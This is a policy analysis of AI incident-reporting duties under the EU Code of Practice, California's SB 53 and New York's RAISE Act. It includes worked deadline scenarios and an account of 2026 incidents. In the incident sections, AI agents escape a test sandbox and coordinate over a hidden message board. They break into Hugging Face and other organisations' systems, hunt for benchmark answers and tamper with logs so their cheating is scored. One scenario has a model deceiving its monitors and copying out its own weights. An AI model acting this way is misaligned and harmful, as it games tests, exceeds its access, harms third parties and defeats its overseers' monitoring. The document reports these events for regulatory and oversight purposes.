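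The Code requires signatories to start preserving evidence before an incident. According to its recitals, the relevant information is often dispersed, and a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. A frontier-risk unit therefore needs to know in advance which logs the company keeps, for how long, and whether it can recover the exact version of a model running on a given day. The practice in cybersecurity is to copy affected systems before shutting them down, unless the delay would put people in danger.

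A signatory's initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company reports to the best of its knowledge and notes what it does not yet know. The state reports are shorter and cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use.

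Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, predicted in Cybersecurity Law Report that companies might struggle to meet New York's 72-hour deadline because of the "chaos" of working out why and how something went wrong. Her concern is reasonable, but the first New York report does not have to explain why the incident happened. The difficult part is deciding in that time whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

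JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their whole response around New York's deadline, but some incidents must be reported sooner. The Code allows only two days when a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and both states require companies to notify the police or another authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts lives in immediate danger.

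A signatory can leave the root-cause analysis for a later report. That report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also include related patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as data on near misses, which the Code defines as situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but a unit that does not log them will have no such data to include.

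Measure 9.2 requires signatories to investigate incidents to inform their risk assessment. A theft might show, for example, that the safety margin in a Model Report depended on a security measure that did not work. This investigation gives technical staff substantial work after the lawyers have filed the first report, and neither state law requires it.

Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Act legal noticed that the Commission's template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the draft form for high-risk systems has one. Companies must keep the documentation for five years from the incident or from the date of each document, whichever is later.

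Both state laws require large developers to publish frameworks covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Anthropic's compliance framework covers its response to incidents. xAI's August 2025 framework listed measures to contain harm, but these do not make clear when xAI would start counting time toward a reporting deadline. To judge whether a company could meet a 72-hour deadline, a reader would also need to know who may file a report and who takes over when that person is unreachable.

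Neither state clearly requires that level of detail, although New York's law, unlike California's, calls for a description "in detail". Companies also have a reason not to volunteer it, since a promise to review every alert within six hours would become enforceable like the rest of the framework.

### A theft of model weights on 1 March 2027

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer that has signed the Code learns that criminals have copied the weights of its newest model. The model counts as a frontier model in both states, and nobody has been injured.

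The Code lists the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office must have a report by Saturday 6 March. A signatory would gain little by arguing that the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident prevails over the Code's wording, because the Commission judges signatories by whether they follow the Code. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists what the Act's definition covers: deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that has harmed nobody fits only if the loss of the weights counts as harm to property.

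California requires no report because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. New York's final definition is the same, so it requires no report either. Older summaries, such as Jones Walker's, still list the theft of weights as an incident under New York's law because they describe the text before the amendment.

The whistleblower chapter of California's labour law has a wider definition that includes thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property. This definition affects which employees are protected, not what the company must report. A security engineer responsible for preventing such thefts may therefore be a covered employee, even though the company has no duty to report this theft to the state.

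Now suppose the company learns at the same time that the thieves used the model to attack a factory, where a machine injured a worker. If the injury resulted from the theft, this is a critical safety incident under both states' laws. The company must report it to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and to Cal OES by 16 March. Its report to the AI Office on the breach is still due on 6 March, and can also cover the worker's injury if that injury is serious. If the attack is continuing and other workers are in danger, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

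| What the company learns on 1 March | AI Office | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals copied the weights; nobody is hurt | 6 March | No report | No report |
| They also used the model in an attack that injured a worker | 6 March | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| The model deceived its monitors and copied its own weights out, raising catastrophic risk; nobody is hurt | 6 March | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. |

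The states' rule on deception requires a report about the self-copying model even without an injury. A report may also be required because both laws count damage above 1 billion dollars, including damage to intangible property, as catastrophic when a model evades its developer's control. A company could argue that it has lost nothing because it still has its own copy, and no court has decided the point. This second ground would not apply if human thieves took the same file, because the model itself would have done nothing.

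The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the theft of a model alone does not count as one until someone is hurt. If the thieves announced that they would use the model against a hospital the next day, neither law, read literally, would require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, and other laws might require them to.

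The injury may also come to light much later. If the developer knew only about the theft in March, and a security firm sent it good evidence on 10 May linking the factory attack to the stolen model, New York's deadline would probably fall on 13 May. In California, the company could claim that it discovered the incident only when it finished its own checks on 1 June, which would give it until 16 June. It would struggle to defend that date, because it would already have explained to New York in May why the event qualified as an incident. New York's stricter trigger could therefore force earlier reports in California too.

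Meanwhile the company would still have to send the EU updates, the first by 3 April if it filed on 6 March. It cannot get the weights back, but it could still close the case. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company itself judges whether it has done this. If it closed the case on 30 June, the final report would be due by 29 August 2027, and the company would have to keep that report until at least August 2032.

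### Reporting too much, too little or too late

A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies has some reason to report it anyway. The state laws set no penalty for an unnecessary report made in good faith, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. But too many weak reports would strain the two state offices, which must review every report a developer sends. New York's office had only just begun hiring in the autumn of 2026. Writing reports also takes time from the staff who are trying to contain the incident.

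Precautionary reports also carry a legal risk, because the state form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a company writes that its model deceived its monitors, the attorney general could use that statement against it, even if a later investigation finds a software fault. OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5.3-Codex caused it a similar difficulty. Lawyers will probably advise companies to write that an event "may" qualify, and to amend the report later.

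The Code's recitals are meant to reduce this fear by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Act legal compares this to Europe's data-protection rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but questions whether it will hold in practice. The doubt is justified, because the wording does not give the company immunity. A final report has to describe failed safeguards, and the AI Office could use that description to ask whether the company had met its security commitments. The principle is still useful because it protects a company from the argument that it must have done wrong because it reported.

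Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains an equivalent sentence. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which limits publicity, but DIGIT must consider passing the reports to the attorney general, who can sue. The RAISE Act does preserve a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Large developers have an incentive to under-report incidents, because the state penalties for hiding one are small beside their revenue and they might avoid embarrassing questions from regulators and customers. But a company that hid an incident would need its staff, outside researchers and the victims to stay silent, and any of them can report it to the state. Anyone on the response team who thought the company was breaking SB 53 would have the law's whistleblower protection.

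Honest under-reporting may be more common. The definitions use terms that require judgment, such as "materially contribute" and "materially increased", and a team that wants to finish its work will tend not to report when in doubt. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly treat as immaterial or unforeseeable. He saw this as sensible flexibility that spares companies from planning for far-fetched scenarios. The same flexibility could lead two careful companies to opposite conclusions about the same event. Mohan thought it unclear how DFS would enforce standards like this one, as opposed to simple duties to file forms and pay fees.

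Delayed discovery is the hardest problem to police because a company can delay without lying. It can wait for a complete forensic report, or leave an outside researcher's warning in an inbox that nobody checks at weekends. New York's wording covers the first case, since the facts may support a reasonable belief before the report is finished. It may also cover the second, though a company would argue that it had not learned facts nobody had read. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, so failing to check outside sources could itself be a breach. California relies on whatever commitments the company makes in its framework about identifying incidents.

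State laws may not require a company to report a serious breach caused by its model if no one is injured. The agent incidents of summer 2026 exposed this gap, and proposals for wider definitions followed. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and DIGIT must do the same starting a year later. A low count could mean that models are safe, that definitions are narrow or that companies are slow to recognise incidents, and the summaries will not necessarily show which.

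## Summer 2026: unauthorised access by AI agents tests the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks but learned of its role only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. In California's view, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state. Under the EU Code, OpenAI may have had five days to tell the AI Office.

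### Who noticed the attack, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, much as the Code expects evaluators to do. It ran the test in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through a shared server that supplied their software packages, then searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's answers. An internal research prototype did most of this, alongside agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

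The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
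| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server, and took it offline | Security staff; the server's vendor heard of the flaw the next day |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public |
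| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two events | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident, after it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company to have them revoked. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while responding to a break-in on its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

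Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who answered them treated them as faults in a server and a test. OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

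A specialist in model testing might have read the same alerts differently. When agents coordinate to bypass a control, that is evidence of what a model can do, which frontier-risk units exist to assess. This is a good reason to have such a specialist on the triage desk.

### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own sandbox, had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by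 tampering with logs (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

The review's terms excluded the questions that matter most for reporting. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes both the warnings and the discovery. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives a longer window, starting on 26 June. The investigators also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

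Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI. Hugging Face's announcement independently establishes the date of 16 July, but no comparable evidence shows when someone at OpenAI first had enough information to suspect the company's own agents, which is when the Code's deadline would start. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

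### Why California expected no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. The two that cover model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the attack injured nobody. The third requires harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The harm to Hugging Face fell far short of the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk.

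The fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, is a closer fit because it requires no injury. The statute makes an exception only for tests designed to elicit the deception, although Mission Local treats the exception as covering any incident during a test. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking and did not ask the agents to leave their sandbox or tamper with logs, so the exception probably does not apply.

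The remaining requirement is that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arguably it did, since OpenAI called the attack an unprecedented cyber incident and the definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control. But the agents were trying to score well on a test, and nothing they did at Hugging Face came near the scale of harm in the statute. Cal OES's reading is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about risk as well as on the absence of injuries, and no court has ruled on it.

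If the fourth category had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after 20 July. New York's law uses the same definition, so the same question would have arisen had that law been in force, with any report due by 23 July.

OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53, but that does not show that it complied with the rest of the law. The provisions on frameworks and internal use concern models like its internal prototype, which spent weeks evading network controls. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack and could pursue a breach of the framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

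### Five days under the Code

OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so its deadline depends on whether the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack is difficult to call minor, because the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. If it was a serious breach, the five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, fell on Saturday 25 July.

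The reporting clock arguably started earlier. The Code counts the theft of a developer's own model weights as a serious breach, so a breach need not have an outside victim. If the takeover of the package server qualified, the clock started by 5 July and the report was due by 10 July, the day before agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could answer that it had taken the server offline and found no harm outside the company. But a lower reporting threshold might have let a regulator ask, before the worst happened, why the tests were resuming.

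*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but that does not establish when. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and updated it twice that month, naming the outside firms and internal committees involved but no regulator. There is therefore no public evidence of whether it met the 25 July deadline. Even a late report would have carried little immediate risk of a fine, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

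OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to report. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the prototype was never meant for release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by Euronews, notes that specialists doubt the Act covers such tests. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

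Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied data from a private dataset. This weakens OpenAI's position because the underlying model was on sale, even though OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' version has. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be much harder to bring within the Act, although the Act's recitals refer to incidents during development.

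### Incidents that monitoring missed

The Hugging Face case led developers to search their own records, and the results suggest that live monitoring had missed a good deal. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had entered the production systems of real organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, without needing newly discovered flaws.

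Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, though the evaluations went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Software that one model had published ran on 15 systems. The Code's deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, so a company that finds an April breach in July can still report it on time. This is fair to a developer that could not have known earlier, but the deadline does nothing for the victim while a breach goes undetected.

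Outsiders noticed a case in Germany, where thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant site for German-speaking developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), and some of the agents tried to exploit flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

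This time the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The Next Web could not establish which of the Code's deadlines OpenAI had applied. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so neither the five-day deadline for a security breach nor the fifteen-day deadline for serious harm clearly applied, and OpenAI may have reported more than it had to.

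In a separate case known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the Act leaves unclear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Informal contact informs the regulator early, but without the specified information and later updates that the Code requires of a report.

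Neither the Code nor the American state laws oblige a developer to warn a government outside their jurisdiction when the developer's agents have entered that government's systems. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. That is at least twice as long as the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Unless another law applied, OpenAI could decide when to notify Australia.

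### What the companies changed

OpenAI first tried to contain the agents. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment off from the internet. By 23 July it had shut down work on the prototype's family of models and locked away their weights, though it found another copy still running six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

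The pauses then spread to other models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

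Despite these steps, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI already used automated systems to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mainly on agents that write code for its own staff. It is now extending them to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These internal deadlines are far shorter than any in the Code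 or the state laws.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after the event, having improved its detection of exactly this behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar case. An alert would not have been enough either, because staff received alerts in June and early July and the tests continued or soon resumed. The new instruction to pause when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

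OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The examples it gives of decisions include whether to notify affected parties, but not whether to notify a regulator. A company with legal reporting deadlines would benefit from assigning that decision too.

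Anthropic moved engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is some of the clearest evidence of a developer changing its staffing in response to catastrophic-risk concerns, but its testing teams did not necessarily gain staff. The incidents showed why both companies need engineers who can contain a model during a test. Frontier-risk units had relied on such engineers without necessarily having authority over them.

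Little of this can be traced to the new laws. In its report, OpenAI justifies its plan by citing the technical lessons of the attack. In July the company promised to review the case with its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework, which is its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework.

OpenAI says outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel" were among those who guided its response. But companies commonly run breach investigations this way to protect themselves in litigation, whether or not AI laws apply. The EU may have had some influence, because a serious-incident report has to describe corrective measures, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier insisted that OpenAI be precise about them. But most of the changes began before the Commission could fine anyone, and Californian officials thought no report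 was due. Public embarrassment and the technical danger explain the changes better.

### The argument over a lower threshold

Senator Scott Wiener saw the attack as proof that California had chosen the wrong law. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill that included outside audits and a shutdown requirement, would have covered it "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Calvin argued that the bill would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto had set the state back about two years.

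The argument is convincing on reporting and on audits. Outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them in, and OpenAI set the limits. An auditor with a legal mandate could at least have asked what happened in May and June. The San Francisco Public Press found that the legislature also narrowed SB 53 before passing it, so that developers have to report code theft only if it causes physical harm.

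The shutdown requirement would probably have made less difference, because OpenAI was able to stop ExploitGym on 27 June but its on-call staff advised that it did not have to. An annual audit could easily have missed a message board that existed for only a few months.

Newsom's veto message had warned against restricting large developers at the expense of innovation. In 2026, his office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

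There are also practical reasons for a high threshold. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem in training and evaluations. If companies had to report every instance, a small state office could receive more reports than it could read. Companies might also test less aggressively if each surprising result went to an agency that shares information with prosecutors. A rule based on injury is also easier to apply than one based on how alarming a model's behaviour seems.

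Those reasons count against reporting every instance of misaligned behaviour, but they do not make an injury threshold necessary. Requiring developers to report whenever their models gain unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be about as easy to apply as such a threshold. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the three organisations Anthropic identified and the Medicare portal, but not routine cheating on tests. The German wiki would remain a borderline case, since the agents mostly posted on a site that anyone could edit.

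In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). After the wiki case, it complained that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, as PYMNTS reported, and promised a disclosure framework of its own. Until lawmakers act, developers decide whether to report most such incidents to a government.

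## From August 2026: working with the EU AI Office under enforcement

Developers still judge for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report, but the European Commission can now demand an explanation. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had applied to developers for a year without any threat of a fine. The AI Office enforces them on the Commission's behalf. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Frontier-risk units now write for officials who can test their models, order changes and fine their employers.

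### What the Commission can do

Four articles of the AI Act set out the powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | Whenever it needs to check, with a stated purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code | When the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists |
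| 93 | Require the developer to comply, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | When the developer, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the rules, withholds or misstates information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure |

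The 3% limit exceeds the 15 million euro limit once a developer's turnover passes 500 million euros. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros, while California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 1 million dollars. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

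The same maximum fine applies to an inadequate risk assessment and to a misleading answer about it. A tester who mistakenly gives the AI Office a wrong figure could therefore expose the company to a large fine if the company was negligent. Under Article 91, a company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Both rules encourage companies to have lawyers check what testers write.

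A case can also end without a fine. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests information, access or measures. If, in a dialogue about measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A safeguard that a frontier-risk unit suggested in a meeting could become a legal obligation, much as a sentence in a published framework does in California.

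Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. That is plausible for a frontier developer too, since losing access to a large market for a few weeks could be expensive.

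According to the Future of Life Institute, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Claude Opus 4 is one of these models. The extra time probably makes little difference to frontier-risk units, because the leading developers replace their models quickly.

### The recurring work

The Code sets most of the dates but does not assign the tasks to particular staff. The right-hand column of the table is based on the knowledge each task requires.

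| Task | When | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of the company learning that it will | Legal staff, with figures from the training team |
| Give access to the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it or an update | Legal staff, with the unit explaining technical changes |
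| Deliver the Model Report | By release | The unit, with executives supplying the reasons for going ahead |
| Answer follow-up questions | By the deadline in the request | Legal staff to coordinate; testers and security staff to answer |
| Supply more evaluation samples | When the AI Office asks | Testers and the engineers who keep the test records |
| Protect confidential material | With every transfer | Lawyers and security staff |

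Article 52 of the Act requires notification from non-signatories too. When notifying, a developer that reaches the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, despite the computing power used to train it. That argument needs testers to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, although lawyers can file the notification itself.

Requests for more samples are the most technically demanding. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 11 of 100 hacking challenges and includes five randomly chosen runs, the minimum under the Code. An official notices that the model stopped in two of them because a tool crashed. The official can ask for many more runs, perhaps all 89 failures, to find out whether the low score reflects the model's ability or faulty software.

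To answer, the unit needs to have kept the transcripts, the model version and the test software. It also needs someone who can explain why the tool crashed and whether the test is worth repeating. If it kept only the scores, the company would have to repeat the test or admit that it cannot support its own figure. A company cannot use random selection to leave out an alarming run, because the Code also requires any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

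Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office almost unredacted, so they must rely on officials to protect the trade secrets in them. Under the Code's recitals, the office handles this material according to Article 78 of the Act, which requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the recitals, a company's statements about future models are also subject to change, so a developer can revise the plans it has described without having misled anyone.

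Some of the material companies send to the AI Office is dangerous as well as commercially sensitive. A transcript of a model explaining a step in making a pathogen could help an attacker, so the company's security staff have to plan how to transfer it. The AI Office can specify a secure channel for Model Reports.

Outside evaluators can also report to the AI Office directly. A signatory normally describes the access and resources it gave them, but it can instead arrange for the evaluators to send that information themselves when it submits its report, so officials get an account that the developer did not write.

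### Calendar for a launch on 1 March 2027

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code places its first model with systemic risk on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the following dates.

| Date | What the developer must do | How the Code sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirm its framework | Two weeks before release, or four weeks after notification if that is earlier |
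| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March 2027 | Deliver the Model Report, or an interim version | By release |
| 22 March 2027 | Deliver the full Model Report, if it sent an interim version | 15 business days after release |
| 1 September 2027 | Deliver an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Six months after release |
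| 1 March 2028 | Complete a framework assessment | Twelve months after release |

The framework will often be due well before 15 February. Under the four-week limit, the February date holds only for a developer that notified the Commission on or after 18 January. But a developer must notify within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold, and usually plans the computing power for a large training run in advance. If it settled those plans on 5 October 2026, it would have to notify by 19 October and confirm its framework by 16 November, fifteen weeks before launch. The unit would need to write the risk tiers and forecasts while the model was still in training.

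An interim report gives the developer until 22 March to finish writing, but no extra time to test or decide. The developer must complete the full assessment before release, and the interim version must contain the full justification for accepting the risks and any developments that affect risk beyond that model. The extension is also available only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, so a company that gave evasive answers to earlier questions might lose those three weeks.

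The September update applies only to models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. The developer can skip it in three cases:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk the developer identified.

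A developer planning a stronger model for 20 September could therefore skip the update for the March model and concentrate on the new report. Since frontier developers release models often, many may rarely write a six-month update. The Code does not specify whether the six months run from the release or from the delivery of the last report. A developer that delivered its full report on 22 March might therefore argue for a date later in September, though the earlier date is safer.

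A deliberate change to the model can require an earlier update. For example, if the developer adds tools in June that materially change the model's capabilities, it must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches customers. If the developer confirms the update on Monday 7 June, the AI Office must have access to the updated report by 14 June. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, in addition to any incident report.

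An incident that casts doubt on the company's safeguards could also bring the framework assessment forward from 2028. Later models do not need a new framework, so a developer has less to draft for its second launch than for its first. Each new model still needs its own testing and, in most cases, its own report, and the unit does most of that work.

### Information requests, August to December 2026

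The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the Office's first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date is more likely.

One set of requests covered model security, the use of independent evaluators and monitoring after release. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies involved. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that she said in November that every company had replied.

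Mondaq describes another set, on copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about the other AI systems the office supervises need not answer, but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. It is unclear whether the same applies to general-purpose models, since Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a request under Article 91. This has not been tested for the safety questions, because the companies answered them.

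After the summer's incidents, the Commission turned its attention to particular companies. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

In October the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a second-hand account, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

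On 6 November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

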